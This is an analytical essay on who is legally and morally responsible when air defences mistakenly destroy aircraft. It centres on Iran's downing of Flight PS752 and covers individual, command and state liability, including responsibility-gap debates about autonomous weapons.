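Iran's precautions for civilian flights depended heavily on this exchange of information. Planners foresaw that air defences might mistake a departing airliner for an attacker. They rated the risk as low while forces were only on alert, and required air traffic controllers to consult air defence before an aircraft started its engines. The controllers did this for PS752, so headquarters was informed of the flight, but the consultation did not ensure that missile crews could recognise it.

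Closing the airspace would have given more protection. Iran cleared four routes in the west and stopped traffic to and from Iraq, but left Tehran's international airport open. It published no warning to airlines until after the shootdown, according to *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (Fox and Van Themsche, 2021), a statement by two officials of Canada's Transportation Safety Board.

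### One operator, or a failure of command?

Iran's account of the military errors focuses on the operator. Fox and Van Themsche found this account plausible but said that Iran had provided no evidence for it. The final report did not explain in detail how the misalignment happened, what training the operator had, or why the required contact with headquarters failed. The AAIB maintained that military activities were outside the scope of a civil accident investigation. The two Canadians disagreed and concluded that the report described what had happened but not why.

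The AAIB had better evidence about the missiles than about the decisions behind them. Its investigators compared flight recorders and radar data with a construction site caretaker's phone video of the second missile. These sources can establish when and where the missiles flew, but not what the operator saw or what orders he had. For that, the AAIB relied on the military, although it says its team saw evidence confirming the military's account.

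The Canadian government's Forensic Team had no access to the launcher, its crew or its records, but it examined the chain of command more closely. The team concluded in *Key Finding 3* that the operator had probably misidentified the airliner, and it had no information contradicting Iran's claim that he fired without approval. It thought the alert had probably moved authority to fire to a lower level than usual, but that the operator was very unlikely to have been given that authority. It also found that command and control over the launcher had failed, and that the shootdown would not have happened had they worked properly.

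Its main argument concerns the nine aircraft that left the airport before PS752 that night, four of them after the launcher moved at 04:54. If the crew was tracking those four and reporting them to headquarters, each would have appeared in the wrong direction, and each report would have given a superior a chance to notice the error.

If Iran's timetable is right, most of these chances did not exist. It says the launcher was on standby until 06:07. The last of the four had left almost half an hour earlier, and PS752 was the first airliner to leave the airport after that time. The Forensic Team calls the standby claim "questionable", because a crew would normally put its launcher into operation straight after a move when the threat was so high. That is a reasonable inference from military practice, but it does not establish what this crew did. Iran could settle the point by publishing the launcher's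 logs.

Part of the criticism holds even if Iran's timetable is correct. Commanders let a recently moved launcher operate with a directional error of more than 90 degrees. Comparing its display with the known position of a single aircraft would have revealed the error.

The lost message also raises questions about the people who ran the network. The commander of the Guards' aerospace force suggested jamming or an overloaded system as the cause. Tehran's military prosecutor said no solid evidence supported theories of a cyberattack or disruption of the defence network. The Forensic Team found no sign of jamming and considered overload more likely. On the cockpit recording, the captain noted that both GPS receivers had stopped giving valid data, which may hint at interference. But he first mentioned this 24 seconds after the operator's message, and losing satellite navigation would not explain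 a failed military call.

An overload would suggest a failure by the commanders, who should have expected heavy traffic during an alert. The Forensic Team notes that Iran has not credibly explained why its planners provided no backup line of communication. The two accounts are therefore compatible on the main point. The operator broke the rule, and his superiors had made 176 lives depend on his compliance by leaving so few other safeguards.

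### The trial in Tehran

On 16 April 2023 a military court in Tehran sentenced ten members of the armed forces. Human Rights Watch (2023) reports that the commander of the Tor-M1 received 13 years in prison, of which 10 were enforceable, and that the other nine received between one and three years. According to Aviación al Día's *Iran sentences 10 military personnel for downing Ukraine Airlines plane in 2020* (2023), the court gave the commander three years for the deaths and ten for "ignoring safety protocols", and he was to serve only the longer term.

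The court therefore punished the breach of procedure more than three times as heavily as the killings, which it attributed to ignorance and mistake. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 made a similar mistake but had followed its procedures, and nobody was disciplined. According to IMNA, the Iranian judiciary said the commander had fired twice against the control centre's orders. That is hard to reconcile with a message that never reached the centre, unless the judiciary meant the standing order to hold fire.

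Victims' families rejected the verdict, saying Iran had failed to try the people most responsible, according to VOI's *Iran's Missile Defense System Commander Sentenced To 13 Years In Prison*. Human Rights Watch says the trial lacked any transparency and that the authorities gave families no details of the judicial investigation. It also reports that officials interfered with burials and pressed relatives to accept "martyrdom" status for the dead. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom said jointly that the trials and verdicts had brought the families neither truth nor justice. Iran has offered each family $150,000 in compensation, according to DW's *Iran jails 10 troops for downing Ukrainian airliner* (2023).

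### The international cases

The same four countries have brought two cases against Iran under different treaties. One, at the ICJ, relies on the 1971 Montreal Convention, which requires states to prevent and punish offences against civil aviation. The four allege, among other things, that Iran did not conduct an impartial, transparent and fair investigation and prosecution. The other, before the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, concerns the shooting itself. It relies on Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention, which the four say prohibits using weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

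The four countries filed the ICJ case in July 2023, after failing to agree with Iran on arbitration, and submitted their full written argument in October 2024. *The Case Timeline*, by the victims' families' association PS752 Justice, records that Iran challenged the Court's jurisdiction on 16 January 2025, which suspended the proceedings on the merits. The four countries answered Iran's objections in May 2025.

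The ICAO case began on 8 January 2024, four years to the day after the shootdown. Iran objected that the four states had not negotiated in good faith, because they demanded that it first admit breaking the treaties. It also argued that the United Kingdom had no standing without proof that British nationals were on board. On 17 March 2025 the Council rejected the objections by 21 votes to 4, with 8 abstentions. Brazil dissented, saying that requiring an admission of responsibility did not seem compatible with genuine negotiation.

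Iran appealed to the ICJ a month later. It repeated its objections and complained that the Council had held one vote on two separate objections and had later changed its stated reason for letting the United Kingdom take part. Iran accepts that its missiles hit the airliner and that the crew lacked permission, but denies having breached either treaty. The appeal concerns only whether the Council may hear the case and whether it followed a fair procedure, so it will not decide whether a state is responsible for a soldier who disobeys orders.

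The ICAO proceedings are on hold until the Court rules. Interfax-Ukraine (2026) reported that the four countries filed their reply to the appeal on 27 March 2026. By early December 2026 the Court did not appear to have ruled on the appeal or on Iran's objections in the Montreal Convention case, so nearly seven years after the shootdown no international body had decided whether Iran broke the law.

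The families have had more success in changing how states investigate such disasters. Under the existing rules, Iran led the inquiry into a shootdown by its own military. PS752 Justice reports that the ICAO Council has adopted an amendment to Annex 13, the international standard for accident investigations, to address conflicts of interest and strengthen investigators' independence. The amendment takes effect on 23 November 2028, more than seven years after Iran completed its report on PS752.

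## Which people are held responsible for a mistaken engagement?

An Iranian court sentenced the commander of the launcher that destroyed Flight PS752 to ten enforceable years in prison. US Central Command disciplined nobody for the Patriot launches that killed three coalition airmen in 2003. The US Navy has not disclosed its penalties for the USS Gettysburg's shots, although the captain left command. In each case, somebody mistook a friendly or civilian aircraft for an attacker. One large difference is that the Iranian crew had also broken a standing order.

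Superiors can reprimand or dismiss an officer for poor judgement alone, but courts require more. To prove dereliction of duty under US military law, a prosecutor has to show that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed to perform it, even if only through neglect. A war-crimes prosecutor normally has to prove intent, which someone who makes an honest mistake lacks.

| Role | Main duty | What an accuser must prove | Usual consequence |
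|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Check the target, obey limits, stop a shot that is clearly mistaken | A broken order, or neglect of a check that there was time to make | None if the crew followed procedure; otherwise discipline or prosecution |
| Supervising officer | Watch the crew, pass on information, order a halt | Failure to act on a mistake the officer noticed or should have noticed in time | Discipline, often unpublished |
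| Commander who chose the mode | Use the weapon only as tested and approved, with limits that suit the airspace | That the commander knew or should have known the mode was unsafe there | Discipline or none |
| Official who approved the system | Verify the tests, safeguards and legal review | Neglect in the review, and a link to the accident | None on public record |
| Designer | Build a system that stays within its limits, and disclose faults | Knowledge or neglect of the fault that caused the shot | None on public record |
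| Tester | Test in realistic conditions and report problems | That the tester hid or neglected a problem | None on public record |

The last column rests on a handful of accidents, and armed forces often withhold disciplinary results, so it is only a rough guide.

### The duty to cancel an attack

An operator's duties under international law come largely from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects the victims of war. The treaty counts defensive violence as an "attack", so the article can apply to a missile a ship launches to protect itself. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and must not attack if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If it "becomes apparent" after the decision that the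 target is not military or has special protection, or that the harm would be excessive, the attack must be cancelled or suspended.

The article does not say who must take precautions. A speaker at a round table of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021) argued that the duty falls on whoever has the authority and the practical ability to take them. Some states have declared that certain precautions apply only at or above a particular level of command, but the speaker saw no reason to read the treaty that way. On the speaker's view, a junior operator with a working abort control has a duty to use it, while a colonel who recognises an airliner but cannot contact the battery lacks the practical ability to stop the shot. The duty usually lasts until the attack is carried out and sometimes continues during it, so an operator who can destroy an interceptor in flight may have to do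 so.

Which precautions are feasible depends partly on the danger to the crew. *Precautions in Attack*, an outline by the International Committee of the Red Cross, lists protecting a party's own forces as one consideration, to be weighed against the added risk to civilians. A crew with ten seconds left does not have to wait for certainty, but one that had two minutes and never sent an IFF query would find its conduct much harder to defend.

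The words "becomes apparent" also limit the duty, because an operator looking at a false missile symbol may have seen nothing that reveals the mistake. The Protocol tells forces to presume, in case of doubt, that an object normally used for civilian purposes is not serving military ones. That presumption could protect an airliner that the crew recognises as one but suspects of helping the enemy, though it gives little protection to an airliner that appears on the display as a cruise missile.

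Article 57 protects civilians, so any duty to spare the British Tornado or the Gettysburg's returning jets came from orders and national military law. The Protocol's detailed precautions mainly concern civilians on land. For operations at sea or in the air, it more generally requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but the ICRC lists the duty to cancel as a rule of customary law, which binds states that have not joined a treaty.

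The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of Commanders* explains that a commander who breaches these duties can violate humanitarian law without committing a war crime as the International Criminal Court defines it. In practice, the commander's own superiors and national courts then deal with the breach.

### Why an honest error is rarely a war crime

Suppose that, during a war, a battery in automatic mode classifies an airliner as a missile and destroys it. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, rejects the defence that the machine attacked the airliner and the crew did not. A war crime of this kind consists of an act, such as directing an attack, and a circumstance that makes the act criminal, such as the target being civilian. Gaeta argues that the user, meaning the operator or the commander who decides to employ the weapon, performs the act whatever the weapon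 then does, just as someone who fires a faulty artillery shell has still made an attack.

The dispute is therefore about what the operator knew. The *Rome Statute*, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, ordinarily requires both intent and knowledge for criminal responsibility. It defines knowledge as awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility only if it removes the mental element the crime requires. An operator who mistakes an airliner for a missile intends to fire but does not know that the target is civilian, so the mental element is missing.

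Article 32 does not require the mistake to be reasonable, so a careless operator can escape conviction for a war crime, although judges may find it harder to believe that the operator really made a mistake no competent crew would have made. The rule for mistakes about the law is stricter. An operator who knew the target was an airliner could not normally escape conviction by claiming to have thought that shooting down airliners was legal.

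Under Article 33, obeying an order is a defence only if the subordinate had a legal duty to obey, did not know that the order was unlawful, and received an order that was not manifestly unlawful. An operator who shares the commander's mistake gains little from this defence, because they already lack the knowledge needed for guilt. If the operator has recognised the airliner and the commander orders the shot anyway, the defence would fail because the order would be manifestly unlawful, and both could be guilty.

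At least one court has set a lower standard. According to Gaeta, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia seems to have required intent only for making the attack, and to have accepted recklessness about whether the victims were civilians. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the tribunal ruled it was enough that the attacker "should have been aware" that the victims were civilians. A crew that ignored clear signs of an airliner would face a greater risk of conviction under that test than at the International Criminal Court.

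International law prohibits attacks that are not directed at a specific military target, but Gaeta concludes that, under its definitions of war crimes, the International Criminal Court apparently cannot prosecute most of these attacks unless the attacker meant to hit civilians. The exception is an attack on a military target that causes disproportionate civilian harm in an international conflict. A commander who left a gun in automatic mode under a busy air route, without caring what it hit, might break the law of war without committing a crime that the court can try.

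Repeated accidents could make it harder for a user to claim ignorance. Gaeta suggests that a person who attacks with a weapon that has already caused unintended engagements might have the necessary intent. This seems right for a gun that fires on airliners nearly every time one passes, but less convincing for a weapon that rarely errs. In 2003, Patriot shot down about one coalition aircraft per 20,000 sorties. A commander who knew that figure would have known there was a risk, but not that the next shot would hit the wrong aircraft.

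Many mistaken engagements fall outside the law of war crimes. A war crime must be connected with an armed conflict, so a peacetime accident at a guarded base does not qualify. The crimes of prohibited attack concern attacks on civilians and others immune from attack. An allied pilot on a combat mission belongs to neither group, so killing one by mistake is a matter for military discipline or national criminal law.

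### Supervisors and commanders

A supervising officer's main fault is usually an omission, like the carrier group watch captain's failure to order a halt while the Gettysburg was firing. In a disciplinary case, the authorities would have to decide what the officer heard, whether a competent officer would have understood it, and whether an order could still have made a difference. The last is harder to establish against a supervisor than against an operator, because a supervisor's order takes time to reach the operator.

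In law, "command responsibility" has a narrower meaning than the everyday phrase suggests. Article 28 of the *Rome Statute*, as reproduced by Public.Law, makes a military commander criminally responsible for crimes by forces under the commander's effective control. The prosecutor must prove that the commander failed to control those forces properly, knew or should have known in the circumstances that they were committing or about to commit such crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his or her power.

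Command responsibility depends on a crime by subordinates, and a crew that shoots down an airliner by honest mistake has not committed one. The doctrine therefore does not cover their commander, even one who was careless and "should have known". Gaeta treats the weapon as a tool, so it cannot commit the crime either. Command responsibility would apply to a commander who learned that crews were deliberately firing at airliners and did nothing.

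*New Court, Same Division*, an article on command responsibility, accepts that commanders held liable under that doctrine are currently convicted of their subordinates' crimes. It argues for convicting them instead of a separate offence that describes their own failure. That label would be more accurate, but the offence would not cover honest mistakes unless legislators also removed the requirement that subordinates commit a crime.

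A commander who chose automatic mode is more likely to be held responsible for using the weapon than for supervising its crew. Choosing the mode, sector and speed settings is part of the attack, and the commander had more time to decide than the crew did. Intent is still unlikely to be proved, but neglect is easier to prove because US policy requires commanders to use each weapon only as tested and approved, and the settings can be compared with the approval documents.

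### Officials, designers and testers

People who approve, design or test a weapon may have finished their work years before it hits the wrong target. Gaeta argues that programmers cannot in principle be guilty of war crimes when a weapon fails, because they usually work in peacetime and their work has no link to a particular conflict. The legal scholar Marta Bo disagrees. In Gaeta's summary, Bo argues that programmers help decide how the algorithm applies the law of war, and so keep significant control over the weapon even while others use it. On this view, they could be responsible if they could foresee the risk of a crime.

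Gaeta's point about peacetime is weaker when engineers change software during a war. A programmer who widens a battery's target criteria for next week's operation has a clear link to the conflict, though the prosecutor would still have to prove the mental element.

Officials might face a different charge, based on the duty to review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to determine whether a new weapon's use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Gaeta raises the possibility, which she says lawyers have yet to explore, of applying that obligation to the individuals who develop and acquire weapons, so that they could be criminally responsible for a serious failure to carry out the review. The case would be strongest against an official who skipped the review or ignored its result. An official who approved a gun for use on the open sea would have a good defence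 if a commander later placed it beside an airport.

Individual testers are difficult to blame because responsibility is spread across an organisation. Many people could have questioned the assumption that Patriot's operators would compensate for the system's known misclassifications, so it is hard to show that any one of them caused the deaths. Someone who concealed a test result would be easier to blame.

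Designers and testers can also contribute to deaths when a weapon does not fire. Gaeta mentions the Patriot software fault of February 1991, which let a Scud missile hit a barracks in Saudi Arabia and kill 28 Americans. The crimes of prohibited attack do not cover such a failure, because the people who built and ran the defence did not attack anyone.

### The responsibility-gap argument

So far the obstacles have been matters of proof and legal definition. The philosopher Andreas Matthias made a more basic claim in 2004, that some machines will cause harm for which it would be unfair to blame anyone. His argument, which he applied to learning machines in general, has four steps:

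1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person has enough control over it.
2. A learning machine changes its behaviour through contact with its surroundings, and makes mistakes as it does so.
3. Neither its makers nor its users can therefore fully predict or control what it will do.
4. Some of its mistakes will have no author whom it is fair to blame.

*The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) quotes Matthias as saying that the responsibility gap arises because "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions". Matthias thought society must either accept harm for which nobody is responsible or give up such machines and their benefits.

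The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. His first premise is that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He considers three candidates for that responsibility. The programmers may have warned users about the weapon's limits, and they cannot control choices it bases on later experience. The commanding officer did not choose the target, and the more autonomous the weapon is, the less the officer's orders determine what it attacks. The machine chose the target, but punishing it would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that it would be unethical to use such weapons in war.

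The argument does not fit the defences in the known accidents well. People wrote the criteria that Phalanx and Patriot applied, and tests had revealed Patriot's misclassifications before anyone died. Several people could have corrected the problem, so the difficulty was dividing the blame among them. The second premise would be more plausible for a defence that learned to classify aircraft from data and kept learning in service.

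The first premise can also be challenged, because people are often responsible for risks they cannot control once they have taken them. Someone who releases a dangerous animal in a street is responsible if it bites a passer-by, even though they cannot choose whom it bites. Similarly, a commander who deploys a weapon knowing that its behaviour is unpredictable can be at fault for deploying it. Gaeta notes that a weapon with a high risk of unpredictable targeting could be indiscriminate and therefore illegal. This argument does not apply to a rare error in a weapon that passed thorough tests. Matthias may be right that nobody deserves blame in that case, but the same can be true of ordinary machines, such as a well-maintained lorry whose brakes fail.

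Governments have generally refused to accept a gap in responsibility. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a principle that governments adopted in UN talks in 2019, under which humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons because machines cannot be accountable. The principle excludes the machine, one of Sparrow's three candidates, but does not show that blaming either of the others would be fair.

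### Does the person who activates the system keep control?

Calderonio answers Matthias by considering how a machine's activity begins. He imagines an automated car factory that does nothing until a person presses a start button, after which its robots cannot stop until they finish the car or fail. If they build the car as designed, the result is clearly attributable to whoever pressed the button. In a second version, a part is missing and the robots improvise a replacement, producing a car that nobody planned.

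Calderonio denies that the robots decided anything in the second version, because they carried out a program that already allowed them to adapt. In his view they are not agents, so they cannot take responsibility away from people. But he concedes that it may be too much to hold the person who activated them fully responsible for a result that was neither foreseeable nor controllable. His argument therefore rules out blaming the robots without showing that this person deserves the blame, which leaves open Matthias's claim that nobody might deserve it.

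Activation is stronger evidence of responsibility in air defence than in the factory. A watch officer who puts a ship's gun into automatic mode knows that it may fire, has been trained on its settings, and can switch it off. If the gun hits a helicopter flying inside the permitted sector, the officer could have foreseen that kind of accident. After activation, however, the officer's control depends on being able to veto an engagement, and it may be very limited when there are only six seconds to do so.

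### Can commanders record their decisions in advance?

If people cannot make careful decisions during a fast engagement, they might make them beforehand. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes an "advance control directive", in which commanders record, before deploying an autonomous system, what it may do. The idea comes from medicine, where patients can sign an advance care directive stating which treatments they want if they become unable to decide.

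On Devitt's account, a person is morally responsible only if they decide freely, have the necessary knowledge and ability, and can foresee the consequences reasonably well. They are legally responsible only if they direct the system's activities and are accountable for its behaviour. A signature alone would therefore not be enough, and commanders would have to work with the system in development, exercises and simulations before signing. For a very fast system, the simulation would run slowly enough for them to work through each decision. An air defence commander could spend an hour on an engagement that lasts ten seconds, and change the settings if the result was wrong.

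Devitt's method is a good answer to the claim that nobody had control, provided that the commander had considered that kind of accident. Devitt acknowledges that a directive may not explain behaviour that emerges unexpectedly, and leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough. Her method also does not set specific legal requirements. The Tornado case shows the practical difficulty, because Patriot's overly broad criteria were also instructions written in advance.

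According to Blycha and colleagues, Australia's defence department already requires an identifiable "Accountable Officer" for each function that uses AI, and a record of every delegation of authority and transfer of accountability. They propose also turning mission plans into rules that software checks before the system acts. The system would record the officer who approved the plan as the person who set its scope, and the system's authority would lapse outside the permitted area or period, even if it had lost contact with headquarters. Blycha and colleagues are promoting their own design, and their only worked military example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone.

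A reliable record would still help investigators, who had no working data recorders to consult after the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003. But naming an accountable officer beforehand risks putting the blame on the wrong person if that officer has no power to reject unsafe equipment or settings.

### When operators absorb the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a human operator a "moral crumple zone" when the operator absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish developed the idea from cases such as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, where much of the blame fell on operators who had been struggling with confusing automation.

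Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, explain how operators can be held responsible for events they could not have dealt with. Designers often keep a person in the system to handle unexpected events, even if nobody could handle them in the time available. The organisation gives the operator a duty without the authority or means to fulfil it, and after an accident investigators see the duty on paper.

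A road accident shows how the law can reinforce the pattern. In 2019 a Tesla running on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, went through a red light near Los Angeles and killed two people in another car. A court convicted the driver. As Gaeta recounts, it seems not to have mattered that the car was steering itself, because the driver still had a duty to stay vigilant. An operator who supervises a weapon in automatic mode has a similar duty. But a missile operator often has only the incorrect display to go on and cannot check it by looking outside, as a driver can look for a red light.

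The military accidents only partly support Elish's argument that operators take the blame for failures beyond their control. Iran's focus on the operator fits this argument, but the crew could have obeyed the order to hold fire, so the failure was not entirely beyond its control. In the Patriot cases, neither the crews nor the people above them were punished, so protecting operators from unfair blame does not by itself ensure that anyone else is held responsible.

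### Measuring an operator's causal share

Douer and Meyer offer a way to estimate how much an operator really contributes. They measure causal responsibility, meaning the operator's actual influence on outcomes, which is different from moral or legal blame. Their definition, for a machine that recommends and a person who decides, is:

Share = H(X|Y) / H(X) = (H(X,Y) − H(Y)) / H(X)

X is the person's decision and Y is the machine's recommendation. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. An even choice between two options has an entropy of 1, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about the decision that remains once the recommendation is known. The share is 0 if the recommendation always determines the decision, and 1 if the decision is independent of the recommendation.

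Suppose half of the machine's recommendations are to fire, and the operator reverses 5% of all recommendations at random. Half of the final decisions are then still to fire, so H(X) and H(Y) are both 1. The remaining uncertainty is −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95, or about 0.29, and the operator's share is the same. If the operator reverses only 1%, the share is about 0.08. These figures follow from Douer and Meyer's formula, although they do not give this example. The table also shows the effect on accuracy, assuming that 1% of the machine's recommendations are wrong.

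| Recommendations reversed at random | Operator's share | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 2% |
| 5% | 0.29 | 5.9% |
| 50% | 1 | 50% |
| All | 0 | 99% |

Random reversals raise the score because the formula counts any variation that the recommendation does not explain as the operator's contribution, whether it comes from knowledge or from chance. The reversals make decisions worse because nearly all the recommendations were right, so nearly every reversal introduces an error. In the last row, an operator who always does the opposite of the machine's recommendation scores 0, because the machine's output still predicts every decision.

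Douer and Meyer avoid this problem in their own weapon example by assuming a rational operator with independent information. The operator's share then depends mainly on how well each can tell targets from other objects. If the machine is more than twice as good as the operator by a standard measure of detection, the operator's share falls below 20%, and if it is more than three times as good, the share is close to zero. If the two are equally good, the share is 40-60% when both are skilled and 60-80% when both are poor, since the operator has little reason to follow a poor machine. They conclude that keeping a human in the loop does not guarantee a meaningful human role, and that an operator with little to add may interfere needlessly and make the results worse.

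*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two laboratory experiments that tested the model. Participants classified items with the help of systems of varying quality. The predicted shares of responsibility correlated strongly with the participants' measured shares and with their own sense of how much they had contributed. The exception was participants who were poor at the task but had a much better system. They relied on it too little and took on a larger share than was optimal, the opposite of automation bias.

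The model ignores time, which is a serious limitation for air defence. It can give a consent rule and a veto rule the same score, even though an operator who needs seven seconds to decide and has only six will prevent the shot under a consent rule and allow it under a veto rule. The score is also an average over many decisions, so it is more useful to a designer than to a court. An operator who rightly accepts 999 recommendations and then ignores a pilot's radio call on the thousandth has a very low score but is still to blame for that shot.

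An older measure that Douer and Meyer describe is closer to what an investigator of a single accident needs. It sets a person's responsibility at 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other changes that would have made that person's action decisive. If one officer's approval was necessary for a launch, N is 0 and the officer's score is 1. If two officers approved and either approval would have been enough, N is 1 and each officer scores a half. The measure does not account for what either officer could have known, so it can establish who made a difference but not who deserves punishment.

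## When must a state or a manufacturer answer for a mistaken engagement?

An operator who fires on an airliner by honest mistake is rarely a war criminal, but the operator's state may still have broken international law. Under the law of state responsibility, a state must answer for breaches attributable to it by ending the wrongful conduct, offering appropriate assurances that it will not recur, and making reparation. After a mistaken engagement, that could mean correcting the software as well as compensating the victims' families.

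The main rules are in the *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), drawn up by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but many of them reflect customary law. Under the articles, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

### Whose act is it when a machine exceeds its limits?

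Armed forces are organs of the state, so what soldiers do in their official capacity counts as the state's own conduct. Under Article 7 of the International Law Commission's text, this holds even if the organ "exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions". A government therefore cannot escape responsibility by proving that a crew fired without permission, as Iran says the crew that destroyed Flight PS752 did. Otherwise, a state could protect itself by issuing strict orders and doing little to enforce them. The rule does not cover purely private acts, such as a sailor shooting a neighbour in a quarrel at home.

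Article 7 covers organs, persons and entities, and a fire control computer is none of these. If a software error erases a sector boundary and a battery fires into airspace that its crew had closed, no official has exceeded any authority. Boutin argues in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that attribution always requires some human conduct. For an air defence system in automatic mode, she finds that conduct in the decisions to deploy and activate the system and to set the limits within which it may attack. She gives little weight to the operator's power to abort because the operator has so little time and information.

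Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, reaches the same result more directly. The commander who authorises the use of the weapon is an organ of the state, so the use is an act of the state. Boutin thinks a human act must arguably have helped to cause the breach, while Pacholska says attribution does not depend on causation. This disagreement could matter for a weapon whose behaviour no human decision could explain, but it makes little difference for Phalanx or Patriot, because the people who switch them to automatic mode know roughly what the systems will do.

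For future weapons that could rewrite their own rules, Pacholska suggests treating the machine as an agent of the state, so that Article 7 might apply to it directly. Without this step, holding the state responsible would require finding fault with a commander who had used a properly tested weapon in the conditions it was tested for, which she considers unfair. Boutin, who would also hold the state responsible, considers a similar idea but is wary of it because it could support the view that machines have moral agency. Pacholska in effect replies that her proposal concerns only the state's responsibility and gives the machine no moral standing.

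An ally that supplies the weapon or its radar data may also be responsible, but the conditions are stricter. Zigane's *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?* lists three: the ally must know the circumstances that make the act wrongful, it must give its help in order to facilitate the act, and the act must be one that would also be unlawful if the ally committed it. An ally that sends interceptors to a battery which later makes an unexpected mistake would not meet these conditions.

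Whether an act is attributable to a state and whether it is unlawful are separate questions. A state has probably committed no breach if its crew disobeys orders but destroys a real attacker, and it may have committed one even if the crew follows its orders exactly.

### Why force majeure seldom helps

A state whose weapon has malfunctioned may plead force majeure, an excuse for events that it could not prevent. Under Article 23, the state must show that:

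1. an irresistible force or an unforeseen event occurred;
2. this was beyond the state's control; and
3. it made it materially impossible for the state to meet its obligation.

The plea fails if the state's own conduct helped to bring about the situation, or if the state had assumed the risk of it.

*Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict* (Albader, 2023) gives two older examples. In 1906 a French warship at firing practice killed an American on a passing ship. France had not intended the death, but it had been negligent and paid reparation. A military aircraft in distress that accidentally releases its bombs might qualify as a case of force majeure, provided that nobody could have prevented the distress.

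Albader argues that the plea must always fail for autonomous weapons, because a state that deploys one knows it may malfunction or be hacked, and so assumes the risk. Albader cites the 2007 gun accident at Lohatla as a warning that states should have heeded, but that gun was in manual mode, so the accident is weak evidence about autonomy.

The argument is too broad, since any weapon can fail and the same reasoning would rule out force majeure as an excuse for all of them. Albader also compares autonomous weapons with space objects, for which a 1972 convention makes the launching state absolutely liable for damage they cause on the ground or to aircraft in flight. But states created that liability by treaty, and they have not done so for weapons. Pacholska notes that a simple mechanical malfunction usually counts as force majeure, while an overlooked design failure may make the state responsible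 for an inadequate weapons review.

The more modest argument that serious failures usually follow known problems is enough to defeat most pleas. Tests had revealed Patriot's misclassifications before 2003, and the USS Gettysburg's crew had struggled with unreliable equipment for weeks before the ship fired on American jets, so neither problem was unforeseen. A state would have a stronger plea if the cause were a hidden fault in a well-maintained weapon or an intrusion that good security could not have stopped. It would still have to show that it could not have switched the weapon off in time.

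### How much care does the law demand?

A state needs an excuse only if it has broken a rule, and an honest mistake may not break one. Two bodies of law can apply. The law on resort to force, or *jus ad bellum*, governs whether a state may use force against another state. The UN Charter generally prohibits such force but preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". International humanitarian law governs how force is used, including the duty to distinguish civilians from military targets. A warship that fires on a foreign aircraft because the aircraft seems to be attacking may have to comply with both.

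The Charter does not specify how careful a state must be before it concludes that it is under attack. One possible answer is strict liability, under which every mistaken use of force is a breach, however careful the state was. A literal reading of the Charter supports this, since an armed attack either occurred or did not. Strict liability would also spare victims from arguing about secret test results. But it would treat a state that took every precaution the same as one that tested nothing.

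A more widely supported standard allows for an honest and reasonable mistake. The state must have sincerely believed that it faced an attack, and that belief must be one a reasonable state could have held with the same information. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic has tentatively endorsed a limited version for defensive reactions made with no time to deliberate. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, in which legal experts set out the law on cyber operations, similarly judges the decision by the information available when the state made it.

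For attacks during a war, Pacholska finds some support for the same standard. In 2005 the commission that settled claims between Eritrea and Ethiopia accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property, but did not hold Eritrea responsible without evidence of deliberate or indiscriminate attacks. Israel, New Zealand and the United States also officially treat intent as part of the rule. Other lawyers read the duty to distinguish as objective, so that an attack on civilians breaches it even if the attacker made a reasonable mistake.

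Pacholska illustrates the standard with an imaginary base whose close-in defences can fire at people. Villagers fleeing an armed group approach after dark, carrying machetes for protection, and do not respond to lights and audio warnings. In one version, the commander asks sentries to look, they confirm the threat, and the commander approves the shot. If no other precaution was feasible, she considers it defensible to say that the state has not broken the law. A wrong identification is therefore not enough by itself to put the state in breach. In the other version, the system fires without any such check, and the state is in breach because it did not do everything feasible to verify the target. If the target were a missile six seconds away, sentries would have no time to look, so the lack of that check would not count against the state.

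A machine cannot hold an honest belief, so in automatic mode the standard has to apply to the people who chose, tested and activated it. Much of the inquiry is then about decisions made months before the shot. A state could therefore fail the test even though its crew acted reasonably, for example if its criteria for identifying missiles were as broad as those in the Tornado case.

There is no agreed figure for how reliable a weapon must be. In a 2015 report for the research institute SIPRI, Vincent Boulanin noted that a test might show a weapon recognising lawful targets 30, 80 or 100 per cent of the time, and concluded that the acceptable level could only be decided case by case.

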